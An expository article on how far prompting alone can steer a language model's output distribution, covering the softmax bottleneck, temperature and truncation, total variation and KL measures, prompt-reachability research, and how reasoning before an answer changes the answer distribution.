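# Limits on steering a language model's output distribution by prompting alone

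## What does it mean to steer an output distribution with a prompt?

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. A sampling procedure picks one token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities, so the same model can translate a letter or check a contract without retraining.

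Steering a language model's output distribution by prompting means looking for a prompt that makes the outputs occur in the wanted proportions. Most people who write prompts want one good answer, but for some purposes the proportions matter. Simulated survey respondents, for example, should disagree in the same proportions as real people, and a random draw should be fair. The weights (the numbers set during training) and the sampling procedure stay the same. The prompt changes the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output), but nobody edits them directly.

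### One request, followed through the model

Suppose a prompt says "answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3". The software splits this request into tokens and, in the set-up that *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) describes, looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per vocabulary entry. The characters "0.7" are processed like any other text and don't directly set a probability. The transformer, the stack of layers that makes up most of the model, then mixes the vectors and produces the hidden state h, a list of d numbers at the last position, where d is often a few thousand.

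The output layer turns the hidden state into one score per token. With V tokens in the vocabulary it computes z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix with V rows and d columns and b is a list of V constants. The scores z are the logits. The softmax function makes them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model converts its final hidden state, a vector of d numbers, into a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Because V is far larger than d, there are some distributions that no hidden state can produce. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck.

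Output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *SDA* (2025), a paper on aligning models without retraining them, uses the fact that the gap between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. For A and B to have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the model, given the request, puts 0.98 on A and 0.02 on B, a gap of about 3.89. A better prompt would have to reduce the gap to 0.85 while keeping every other token's logit far below both, and it can do so only by changing the hidden state. Whether writing 0.7 in the prompt produces a gap of 0.85 depends on what the model learned in training.

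### Temperature, truncation and who sets them

The sampler uses the model's logits to choose a token. Its best-known setting is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. A low T concentrates probability on the leading tokens, and a high T flattens the distribution. In the example, a temperature of about 4.6 would shrink the logit gap between A and B from 3.89 to 0.85, giving them the right ratio without a change of prompt. But it would also make all the less likely tokens more probable relative to A. A token whose logit is 10 below A's has about 1/22,000 of A's probability at temperature 1 and about a ninth of it at temperature 4.6. The vocabulary contains thousands of such tokens, so the sampler would usually choose neither A nor B.

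At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, although Google's *Content generation parameters* notes that the output can still vary slightly.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-K keeps the K most probable tokens. Top-P keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total reaches P, and discards the rest. In Google's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-P of 0.5 removes C. Google describes applying top-K first, then top-P, then sampling with temperature. Truncation can undo the effect of a successful prompt. If a prompt led the model to assign exactly 0.7 to answer A and 0.3 to the alternative, a top-P of 0.6 would still make it answer A every time, because A's probability alone exceeds 0.6.

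Anyone who runs a model on their own machine controls all of this. On hosted models, the provider decides which settings callers can change, and callers can now change fewer than before. Anthropic let callers of its older Claude models set a temperature between 0 and 1, which could sharpen the distribution but not flatten it. On Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, a request that sets temperature, top-P or top-K can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists the same parameters as ignored. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires callers to remove temperature and top-P whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does.

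The same OpenAI instructions remove the option of reading token probabilities, so a caller who wants to know the model's distribution has to send the request many times and count the outputs. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.98 but not from 0.68.

### Next token, whole response, final answer

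"Output distribution" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The next-token distribution covers a single position in the text. Wang and colleagues study this case by picking a target distribution over the vocabulary and searching for a prompt that makes the model's next-token distribution match it.

The distribution over whole responses gives a probability to each complete text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes this probability as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and all earlier tokens. "A", "A." and "I pick A" are separate responses, each with its own probability. There are V^T possible texts of T tokens, so this distribution contains far more probabilities than a list of V numbers.

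The answer distribution adds up the probabilities of all responses that reach the same final answer. This is the distribution that matters to the user who asked for 70% A and 30% B. If a model writes before it answers, its answer distribution can be very different from its next-token distribution at the moment of answering. For example, a model might first write a random digit, then answer A for 0 to 6 and B for 7 to 9. After the digit, the next token is almost certain, A in some runs and B in others. If the digits are uniform, the answers still come out at 0.7 and 0.3. If the model writes 7 half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the other nine digits, B comes out at about 0.61. That error comes from the choice of digit, and the final step looks just as certain as before.

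Callers now ordinarily observe a model's answer distribution, which is the distribution of final answers over repeated runs, after any reasoning. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains, for example, that callers cannot switch off the reasoning that may precede that model's answer. A theorem about next-token distributions does not apply to answer distributions without further argument.

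### Measuring the miss

Write p for the target (0.7, 0.3) and q for the output (0.98, 0.02), and assume that no other answer occurs.

The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out it is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The maximum is log V, for a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of size V. The target has an entropy of about 0.61 nats and the output about 0.10, so the output is much too predictable. But entropy does not depend on which outcome gets which probability, so the distribution (0.3, 0.7) also has about 0.61 nats even though it reverses the requested probabilities. Wang and colleagues illustrate the limits of entropy with two distributions that both have an entropy of 7.68 but have sharply different shapes. One came from a model they prompted with "I love", and they constructed the other by optimisation.

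Comparing two distributions takes a different kind of measure. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ (|0.7 − 0.98| + |0.3 − 0.02|) = 0.28

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here, a distance of 0.28 means that in the long run 28 of every 100 answers would have to change from A to B.

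KL divergence is the average extra log loss that someone incurs by predicting draws from p with the probabilities in q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.98) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.02) ≈ 0.58 nats

Nearly all of the KL divergence comes from B, which is 15 times as probable under the target as under the output. The order of the arguments matters, since exchanging p and q gives about 0.28 nats, which is close to the TV figure only by coincidence. The two measures can also differ greatly for the same miss. If truncation removed B altogether, TV would rise only from 0.28 to 0.30, while KL would become infinite. A claim that a prompt got close to the target therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

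### Which prompts count, and what it means to reach a target

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, as a user would type them. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors that replace the usual token vectors and need not correspond to any token. Supplying one requires access to the model's input layer, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt of the same length, one whose vectors are all token vectors. A proof that no soft prompt of some length reaches a target therefore rules out hard prompts of that length too, but finding a soft prompt that reaches the target does not show that a hard prompt can.

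A fixed model's reachable set contains every output distribution that some permitted prompt makes it produce. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states an input can drive a system into. Soatto and colleagues applied it to language models but considered only meaningful sentences. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, allow any string of tokens, including gibberish. They call an output reachable from a given starting text if adding some string of tokens to that text makes the model generate the output. They exclude the trivial case in which the prompter types the output in the model's place. They work at temperature 0, so their reachable set contains texts rather than probability distributions. They list as an open problem how close a prompt can bring a model's whole output distribution to a desired one.

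For distributions, exact reachability is too strict to be of much use. There are only finitely many hard prompts up to a given length, hence finitely many distributions that they produce, and there is a continuum of possible targets. A prompt that yields exactly 0.7 would be a stroke of luck. The practical notion is approximate: a target p is reachable within ε if some permitted prompt gives a distribution whose TV from p is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, any prompt that puts between 0.65 and 0.75 on A and the rest on B will do. The output (0.98, 0.02) would pass only if the user tolerated an error of 0.28. (Bhargava and colleagues also use the letter ε, in what they call k-ε controllability. There it bounds the share of target outputs that no prompt of up to k tokens reaches, which is a different quantity from a distance between distributions.)

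The definition should also include the sampler. At temperature 0, every prompt produces one fixed response, apart from small residual variation. The best any prompt can do in the example is then "always A", at a TV of 0.30. The same prompt may reach the target at temperature 1.

### No prompt exists, nobody finds it, or the usual ones fail

If a user sends the request 100 times and gets 98 A's, the failure could have different causes. Perhaps no permitted prompt produces a distribution within the tolerance. Perhaps some odd string does, but it is too hard to find among the vast number of candidates. Or perhaps the wordings people naturally try don't work, but another wording that is no harder to find would.

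Showing that no suitable prompt exists requires either a proof or a check of every candidate. Some cases can be proved using the softmax bottleneck, and Bhargava and colleagues prove another for a single self-attention layer, the component through which tokens exchange information. Checking every candidate is infeasible for all but the shortest prompts. Falcon-7b, one of the models Bhargava and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so there are about 1.5 × 10^48 possible ten-token prompts.

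Researchers who cannot check every prompt use optimisation, so their results depend on the optimiser. Wang and colleagues measure a target's difficulty by the lowest KL that their search finds from several starting prompts, and they report that different starts can lead to significantly different results. The lowest KL found is thus an upper bound on the lowest KL that any prompt could achieve. In one experiment, they fed a model random strings of tokens, recorded the resulting next-token distributions, and used these as targets. Because the original string is a perfect prompt for its target, any remaining error comes from the search, provided that the search may use prompts as long as that string.

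Bhargava and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. They drew target tokens for Falcon-7b from the whole range between its most and least likely continuations, and found a working prompt of at most ten tokens for 46.43% of them. When the search failed, their algorithm returned "Failed to establish reachability", which is the right wording. In discussing the result, they go further and call the remaining tokens unreachable, although they also state that such experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set.

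Evidence from ordinary requests is even weaker on whether a working prompt exists. Reports of biased coin flips show that certain instructions failed on certain models. Even ten thousand failures do not establish that no prompt works for a given model, sampler and tolerance, because a single working prompt would refute that claim. A long run of failures by strong search methods does make the claim more plausible. For a user with limited time, a prompt that nobody can find is no more useful than one that doesn't exist. The difference matters to someone who relies on a model never producing a certain distribution, because another person may search harder and find a prompt that produces it.

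## Which next-token distributions does the output layer rule out?

The softmax bottleneck would put most next-token distributions out of reach even if a prompter could produce any hidden state, which is more control than even a soft prompt gives. This limit is the same for prompts of every length, and anyone who has the matrix W can compute it. If no hidden state produces a distribution, no prompt can produce it either, but a distribution that some hidden state does produce may still be out of reach because there may be no prompt that leads the model to that state.

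### Counting dimensions

Each token has its own row in W, a vector of d numbers known as its output embedding. Call the output embedding of token i wᵢ. The token's logit is the dot product wᵢ·h plus the constant bᵢ, and taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P(i) = wᵢ·h + bᵢ − c, where c = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Across the whole vocabulary, the products wᵢ·h form a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as weights. Subtracting c shifts every log-probability by the same amount, which adds one more direction. The constants bᵢ shift the set of possible log-probability vectors without adding dimensions, so these vectors lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Since h also determines c, the distributions have at most d degrees of freedom. The probability simplex, the set of all distributions over V tokens, has V − 1 degrees of freedom because the probabilities must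 sum to 1.

Godey and Artzi (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model with hidden size d = 4,096 and vocabulary size V = 49,152 in *Lost in Backpropagation*. Its next-token distributions have at most 4,096 degrees of freedom out of 49,151, so its log-probabilities satisfy at least 45,055 independent linear equations at every position of every text. A distribution drawn at random from the simplex would satisfy them with probability zero.

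Most current transformers also normalise the hidden state just before the output layer. In a common version, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of √d (64 when d is 4,096), and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This removes one more degree of freedom and prevents the logits from growing without limit or all shrinking to zero together. In a model without the constants bᵢ, a hidden state of zero would give every token the probability 1/V, but a normalised hidden state is never zero, so the model normally cannot produce a perfectly flat distribution. A temperature setting restores the missing freedom in such a model, because dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing h by T, which a prompt cannot do.

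### The theorem of 2017

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the restriction in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They were thinking about training, and asked whether any choice of weights could make a model match the true next-token distribution of a language in every context.

The true log-probabilities form a table A with one row per context and one column per token. A model's logits form a table of the same shape, but its rank is at most d, the size of the vector fed into the output layer. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built by weighted addition. Adding a constant to every logit in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model only needs to match A up to such shifts, which change the rank by at most 1. Therefore, if d < rank(A) − 1, every possible set of weights gives a wrong distribution in at least one context, however powerful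 the network below the output layer is.

The theorem rules out matching a large and varied collection of distributions with the same matrix W. It does not rule out any single distribution, because a table with one row has rank at most 1, and some W will fit it. For a prompter, though, training has already fixed W, and W determines which individual distributions are excluded.

Yang and colleagues also conjectured that natural language has a table of very high rank, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size. Nobody has the true distribution, so they tested this indirectly, by replacing the softmax with a weighted average of several softmax outputs, each from its own hidden vector. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function of those vectors, so d no longer bounds the rank. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard benchmark, the change reduced a strong model's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.44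 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, and lower is better. Averaging the hidden vectors before the softmax would not have removed the limit, because the average is just another hidden vector. A model that writes before it answers similarly averages probabilities over the texts it could write, which is one reason limits on a single token need not apply to final answers.

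### King, queen, man and woman

The simplest case of an excluded distribution involves four words. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, and training therefore tends to give the two pairs similar differences in their output embeddings. Suppose that the match is exact and that the model has no constants bᵢ:

king − man = queen − woman

Rearranged, king + woman = queen + man. Taking the dot product of both sides with any hidden state gives the same equation for the logits, and exponentiating turns the sums into products:

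P(king) · P(woman) = P(queen) · P(man)

The softmax denominator appears twice on each side and cancels, so the probabilities of "king" and "woman" have the same product as those of "queen" and "man". Suppose a user wants "king" and "woman" to be equally likely, each with probability s. The probabilities of "queen" and "man" must then multiply to s², which means they add up to at least 2s. All four probabilities add up to at least 4s, and their total can't exceed 1, so s is at most 0.25. An equal split therefore gives "king" and "woman" at most half the probability in total, and at that maximum "queen" and "man" take the other half.

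Allowing unequal shares brings the model only a little closer to the target. The closest distribution puts 0.5 on "king", about 0.09 on "woman" and about 0.21 on each of the other two, at a total variation distance of 0.41. Always answering "king" gives a distance of 0.5. No prompt can therefore bring a model with this exact parallelogram near a fair choice between "king" and "woman". The model can get closer to lopsided targets. If "king" gets 99% of the pair's probability, the pair can hold about 83% of the total.

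Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, looked for this effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In one of their prompts, a jester wonders whether a woman or a king should get his first bow, and the text ends just before naming his choice, so both words should be likely. In their illustration, GPT-2 gives "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15, "woman" 0.05 and "man" 0.02, making "queen", which the prompt does not mention, more likely than "woman".

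They also proved a general version. If the output embeddings of a group of words are linearly dependent and all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, then the group contains a subset that no hidden state can rank, with positive logits, above all the other words in the group. Increasing d does not remove this limit as long as the embeddings remain linearly dependent.

Real embeddings satisfy such equations only approximately, and the limit depends heavily on how closely they do. If king + woman = queen + man + e, where e is a small error vector, then the ratio of P(king)P(woman) to P(queen)P(man) is exp(h·e) instead of 1, where h is the hidden state. When "king" and "woman" are equally likely, their maximum combined probability rises from one half to 1/(1 + exp(−h·e/2)). Chang and McCallum give an example with an error of length 0.01 and a hidden state of length 20, so h·e is at most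 0.2 and the maximum rises only to 52.5%. It would be 90% if h·e reached 4.4, and 99% at 9.2.

In the jester example, 0.70 × 0.05 is nearly twelve times 0.15 × 0.02, so the same formula gives an h·e of about 2.5. With an error term of that size, "king" and "woman" could split about 77% of the probability equally. The geometry may well have contributed to the low probability of "woman", but it allowed a value far above 0.05.

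Chang and McCallum built a replacement output layer that forms several hidden vectors from several positions and layers of the network. It improved the perplexity of GPT-2 and of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, about twice as much as Yang's averaging did, with larger gains in ambiguous contexts. These results fit their account, though a richer output layer could help for other reasons. They also cite work by Parthiban and colleagues showing that the rank argument is not enough to explain why averaging softmaxes helps.

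### Which tokens can share the probability

Geometry shows which groups of tokens are in the same position as "king" and "woman". Each output embedding is a point in d-dimensional space, and the convex hull of these points is the smallest convex body that contains them all. A hidden state is an arrow in the same space. A token's logit is how far its point lies in the direction of the arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length. As the arrow grows longer, almost all the probability moves to the points that lie farthest in its direction. These are the points on one face of the hull, which may be a corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

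A group of tokens can therefore take nearly all the probability only if its points are exactly the ones on some face. To share that probability in any ratio, the points must also be the corners of a simplex (a segment, triangle, tetrahedron and so on). The hidden state can then be written as h = t·u + v. The vector u points toward the face, and a large t suppresses every token outside it. The vector v sets the logit differences within the group, and in a simplex it can set them freely. "King" and "woman" cannot take nearly all the probability together, because the segment between them is a diagonal of the parallelogram and crosses the segment from "queen" to "man". "King" and "queen" may be able to, because the segment between them is a side.

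If 100 tokens lie on a circle in two dimensions, each of them is a corner, so each can have a probability close to 1. This fits Godey and Artzi's proof that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. But only neighbours on the circle share an edge, so only 100 of the 4,950 pairs do. Four dimensions are enough to arrange any number of points so that every pair shares an edge.

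Language models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for distributions such as a 70:30 split between "heads" and "tails". Suppose the embeddings were random vectors of length 1, with d = 4,096 dimensions and V = 49,152 tokens, and take the hidden state h = 20(heads + tails). The logits of "heads" and "tails" are then about 20, while nearly all the others lie between −2 and 2. All the other tokens together receive about 0.006% of the probability. Adding 0.42(heads − tails) to the hidden state creates the logit gap of about 0.85 that a 70:30 split requires. The resulting vector has a length of about 28, so the hidden state's normalised length of 64 is more than enough.

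Because trained embeddings are not random, "Heads" with a capital letter probably lies close to "heads" and would take some of its probability, although a user would usually count both as the same answer. Otherwise, the output layer can normally produce a target distribution over two tokens, such as "heads" and "tails". When a model asked for 70:30 gives 98:2, the more likely explanation is that the layers below did not produce the right hidden state.

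The same limit applies to some larger groups of tokens in every model. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The king–woman and queen–man diagonals are such a split in two dimensions. Neither group in a split can take nearly all the probability in equal shares, for the same reason as with the four words. With d = 4,096, any 4,098 tokens include a group of at most 2,049 with this limit. No training method can remove these cases while the vocabulary is larger than d + 1, but they matter in practice only if someone wants nearly all the probability shared equally within one of these groups.

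### Tokens that can never come first

No prompt can make a token rank first if its embedding lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings. Such an embedding is a weighted average of others, so the token's logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. At temperature 0, the sampler therefore never picks that token. The constants bᵢ complicate the condition slightly.

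Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no hidden state can make the most probable. For each token, they first tried a quick method that moves a trial hidden state step by step towards the region where that token is most probable. If that failed, they ran a linear programme that either finds a suitable hidden state or proves that none exists (with each entry of the hidden state limited to the range from −100 to 100). None of the 7 language models had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family with 512-dimensional hidden states. The unreachable tokens were mostly stray characters and damaged fragments, and Grivas and colleagues did not expect them to make translations worse.

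Grivas and colleagues tested old, small models. Newer models with a larger hidden dimension d should have fewer unreachable tokens, which are tokens that can never be the most probable. With 10,000 tokens and random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens once d exceeds about 30. The linear programme that tests whether a token is reachable would also determine whether two particular tokens can tie for the highest probability, if the tie were added as a condition.

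The output layer rules out nearly every complete ranking of the vocabulary. With four tokens and d = 2, only 12 of the 24 orders can occur. For the model with 49,152 tokens, at most about 10^24,200 of the roughly 10^209,000 orders can occur, based on a standard count of the regions that planes cut out of a space. Users don't notice because almost all of the impossible rankings differ only in how they order thousands of tokens that nobody would ever sample.

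### How many of the leading tokens can be right

Most applications need accurate probabilities for the few most likely tokens and a small total probability for the rest. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can give the top m tokens accurate probabilities for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

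The forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* summarises the core of the proof. For m tokens picked at random, one can write down a hidden state that gives them all exactly the same logit. With high probability, every other token has a lower logit, and scaling up the hidden state then widens the gap as much as desired. For random embeddings, a rough version of this calculation puts the limit on m near d/(1 + 2 ln V), which is about 180 tokens when d = 4,096 and V = 49,152. This figure describes a typical group in a random arrangement, so it is compatible with the excluded groups of up to 2,049 tokens that every arrangement contains.

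A network may not be able to learn to compute a suitable hidden state, even if one exists. Computing the hidden state in the proof requires inverting a different matrix for each group of tokens, and the forum post expresses doubt that trained networks do this. The post describes a small network trained to spread probability evenly over whichever tokens it received as input, with a vocabulary far larger than its hidden width. The network learned to do this with rare errors, in which it included one unwanted token. Its weights resembled a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that records which items belong to a set and occasionally reports an item that doesn't. This makes it plausible that ordinary training can find such outputs, but there is no evidence that large models use the same mechanism.

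When a model gets the most likely tokens right, its errors are concentrated among the less likely ones, and truncation removes most of those before sampling. But truncation by a threshold can't keep a good token while dropping a worse one that has a higher probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) presents a method that avoids this problem for errors caused by the bottleneck. The method uses W to identify which tokens may have wrong probabilities because of the bottleneck, regardless of how likely they are, so that the sampler can treat them accordingly.

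Researchers have not agreed on how much the bottleneck limits models overall. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) says that it partly limits expressivity in practice and cites Basri and Jacobs as part of its support, although the title of their paper seems to conflict with that claim.

### Is the rank what keeps models away from their data?

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the high-rank conjecture on actual text by comparing the Pythia models' outputs with how often each token follows a given string in their training data. A model that could represent any distribution would minimize its training loss by reproducing these frequencies. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their training data are public. For 20% of the sampled strings the match was almost perfect, with a total variation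 distance of at most 0.0056, but for many others the outputs were far from the observed frequencies.

To test whether the output layer was responsible, Izzo removed the transformer. He gave each of roughly 84,000 strings its own freely adjustable hidden vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. He fitted these vectors and one shared output matrix to the observed frequencies. The result matched those frequencies far more closely than even the largest trained model did. Rank 2,560 was therefore enough for these strings, and the trained models were not making full use of it.

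This is consistent with Yang's theorem, which concerns exact equality. A table can have very high rank and still lie close, in total variation distance, to one that a small d can produce. The good fit does count against the conjecture that low rank makes models less accurate. But it covers only 84,000 strings, whereas training involved about 300 billion predictions, and Izzo leaves open whether it would persist with many more strings. Half of the strings are also easy cases, with an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, so one continuation dominates and the distribution places few demands on the output layer.

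The hard cases are strings that occur often and have many possible continuations. One is a fragment of program code that comes just before a variable name. It occurs 14,151 times in the data, and its next token has an entropy of 5.74 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 310 tokens. The distance between the 12-billion-parameter model's distribution and the one in the data was 0.79 for this string. Among strings that occur at least 10,000 times, the correlation between entropy and distance was 0.81 for this model.

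For d = 2,560 and a similar vocabulary, the rough formula for random embeddings gives only about 110 tokens, so rank could conceivably contribute to the difficulty in these spread-out cases. Izzo's comparison covers the sample as a whole, so it doesn't show whether rank does. But he also found that the model did better on such distributions when the input was longer. The output matrix is the same at every length, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the layers that compute the hidden state. Either explanation is discouraging for a user who wants a model to spread its choices over hundreds of tokens.

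### Does the harm arise in training?

If a low-rank output layer can represent most of what matters, it is unclear why models with a larger d, or with averaged softmaxes, do better. Godey and Artzi look for an explanation in training. After each prediction, training computes a correction for each of the V logits. To adjust the layers below, it multiplies these V numbers by the transpose of W, which turns them into a correction for the d numbers of the hidden state. This step removes any part of the correction that lies outside the d dimensions of W. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that it removes 95 to 99% of the correction's length.

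They then trained eight models with the same transformer and output layers of different rank, from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million training tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after about 11 billion. In another experiment, each text repeated a single symbol. A model can represent this language perfectly, according to their two-dimensional result. Yet with d = 576, learning grew harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size, 131,072 symbols, training failed at every learning rate they tried.

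Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes the explanation. The part of the correction that never reaches the hidden state still changes W, so the model does not lose it. Lowering the rank of the output layer also restricts both the model's possible outputs and the corrections that flow back. Murugan separated the two effects in a small model with 2.26 million parameters. Halving the rank of the corrections alone raised the loss by 0.059, whereas halving the rank of the output layer raised it by 0.180. The repeated-symbol experiment is also flawed, because 64 repetitions of a symbol in one text amount to a single example. At the largest vocabulary, the model saw about 5 independent examples of each symbol, although Godey and Artzi counted 300 occurrences.

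Murugan's objections to the design are sound, but his own models are about a thousandth the size of theirs, so whether the harm to training occurs in large models is still unknown. The dispute matters to a prompter only indirectly, because a flaw in training could leave a model with badly placed embeddings or with layers that seldom produce a useful hidden state. Whichever side is right, W determines which distributions are excluded once training has ended.

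### Reading the limits from outside

An outsider can find this space without seeing the weights if the model's interface returns log-probabilities. They send the model somewhat more than d + 1 different prompts and write each list of V log-probabilities as a row of a table. They then subtract the first row from all the others to remove the constants bᵢ. The resulting table has rank d + 1, or slightly less where the final normalisation removes a direction. With enough rows, the rank stops growing, and the outsider can infer the model's width from the value at which it stops.

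Finlayson and colleagues exploited this in *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*. Commercial interfaces have usually returned probabilities for only a few leading tokens, but some let callers add a chosen amount to any token's logit. A caller can push an unlikely token into the visible list, read its probability, correct for the added amount, and repeat for the rest of the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues also applied the idea to commercial systems in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

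The method cannot recover W exactly, because multiplying W by any invertible d × d matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every logit the same. This hardly matters for judging targets. An invertible linear map turns faces of the convex hull into faces and simplexes into simplexes, so the recovered version shows the same groups of tokens that can share the probability. Outsiders can't run this test on GPT-6 Astra now that OpenAI no longer returns its token probabilities. If a model's weights are published, anyone can read W from the file and run the linear programme for the tokens they care about.

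## Do the same limits hold for whole responses?

A model that writes some text before it answers can produce answer distributions that its output layer can't produce for a single token. The softmax bottleneck still applies at every position. But the overall answer distribution averages the distributions that follow each possible text, weighted by that text's probability, and this average can have a form that none of those distributions has.

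### Adding up the routes to an answer

Call the prompt x, the intermediate text z and the final answer a. In any one run, the model writes z with probability p(z | x) and then answers a with probability p(a | x, z). Over many runs, the answer distribution is

P(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

If the answer is a single token, each p(a | x, z) is the softmax of one hidden state, and its logarithms satisfy all the linear equations that W imposes. P(a | x) is a weighted average of these softmaxes. Because the average is taken over probabilities rather than their logarithms, it need not satisfy those equations.

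Suppose again that the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram. Each word combines a rank (royal or common) and a sex. The condition P(king) · P(woman) = P(queen) · P(man) means that rank and sex are statistically independent among the four words, so no single hidden state can produce any correlation between them. An even choice between "king" and "woman" would require a perfect correlation.

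Now suppose the model writes A or B with equal probability, and then one word. After A, the word is royal with probability 0.99 and male with probability 0.99. After B, it is common and female with the same probabilities.

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after A | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| after B | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| average | 0.4901 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |

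The attributes are independent in each of the first two rows but not in their average. The average's total variation distance from an even split is about 0.02, compared with 0.41 for the best single step.

The method extends to almost any answer distribution. Before it answers, the model can write a string of 0s and 1s, with the probability of each digit depending on the digits before it. Sixteen digits are enough to give each of 49,152 tokens its own string, and suitable digit probabilities can give the strings any distribution. The model then writes the token that belongs to its string. Every step needs either a choice between two tokens or one nearly certain token, and the output layer can normally produce both. The method can even split the probability equally within a group of tokens that cannot share it in one step. But the other layers must produce a suitable hidden state after every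 string, and the prompt must convey up to 49,151 probabilities.

The intermediate text z has to vary between samples. At temperature 0 the model writes the same z every time, so the sum has only one term. The caller must also ignore z when counting answers. The distribution over complete responses, including both z and the final A or B, is a product of next-token distributions, and the bottleneck limits each of them.

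Yang and colleagues built an output layer that averages K distributions in a similar way. They interpret its weights as an unobserved choice, such as a topic, made before the token. A model that writes A or B makes such a choice in the text itself. The number of alternatives can then grow far beyond a fixed K, since ten binary digits allow 1,024 different sequences.

The network also runs again after each written token, so every route gets a new hidden state. But in Yang's layer, all K distributions and their weights depend on the hidden state at one position. If that state has d numbers, the layer's distributions have at most d degrees of freedom. Their log-probabilities can have a high rank because the distributions form a curved surface, but most distributions over a large vocabulary lie outside it.

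### A table of prompts against continuations

Responses to different prompts could still be closely related, which would limit what a change of prompt can do. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for such relations by building a table with one row for each opening text h, called a history. Each column pairs a continuation f, called a future, with a token that might come next. The entry is that token's logit after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A row that covered all futures would be enough to compute the probability of any response to h.

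The bottleneck does not force this table to have a low rank. Even if the hidden state were a single number, so that the ordinary table of contexts against next tokens had rank 1, that number could depend on h and f in any way. The table indexed by h and f could therefore have any rank up to its size.

Golowich and colleagues cut 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia passages, so in most pairs the history and future were unrelated. To keep the table manageable, they recorded logits only for the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future on its own. They tested two sizes of OLMo, small Llama and Gemma models, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

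They then examined each table's singular values. Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables, and the singular values, listed from largest to smallest, measure the sizes of these pieces. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the best rank-r approximation. In all five models, the i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^−α. The conference version, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), gives values of α from 0.536 for OLMo-7b to 0.573 for Llama-1b. For OLMo-1b before any training, α was 0.374.

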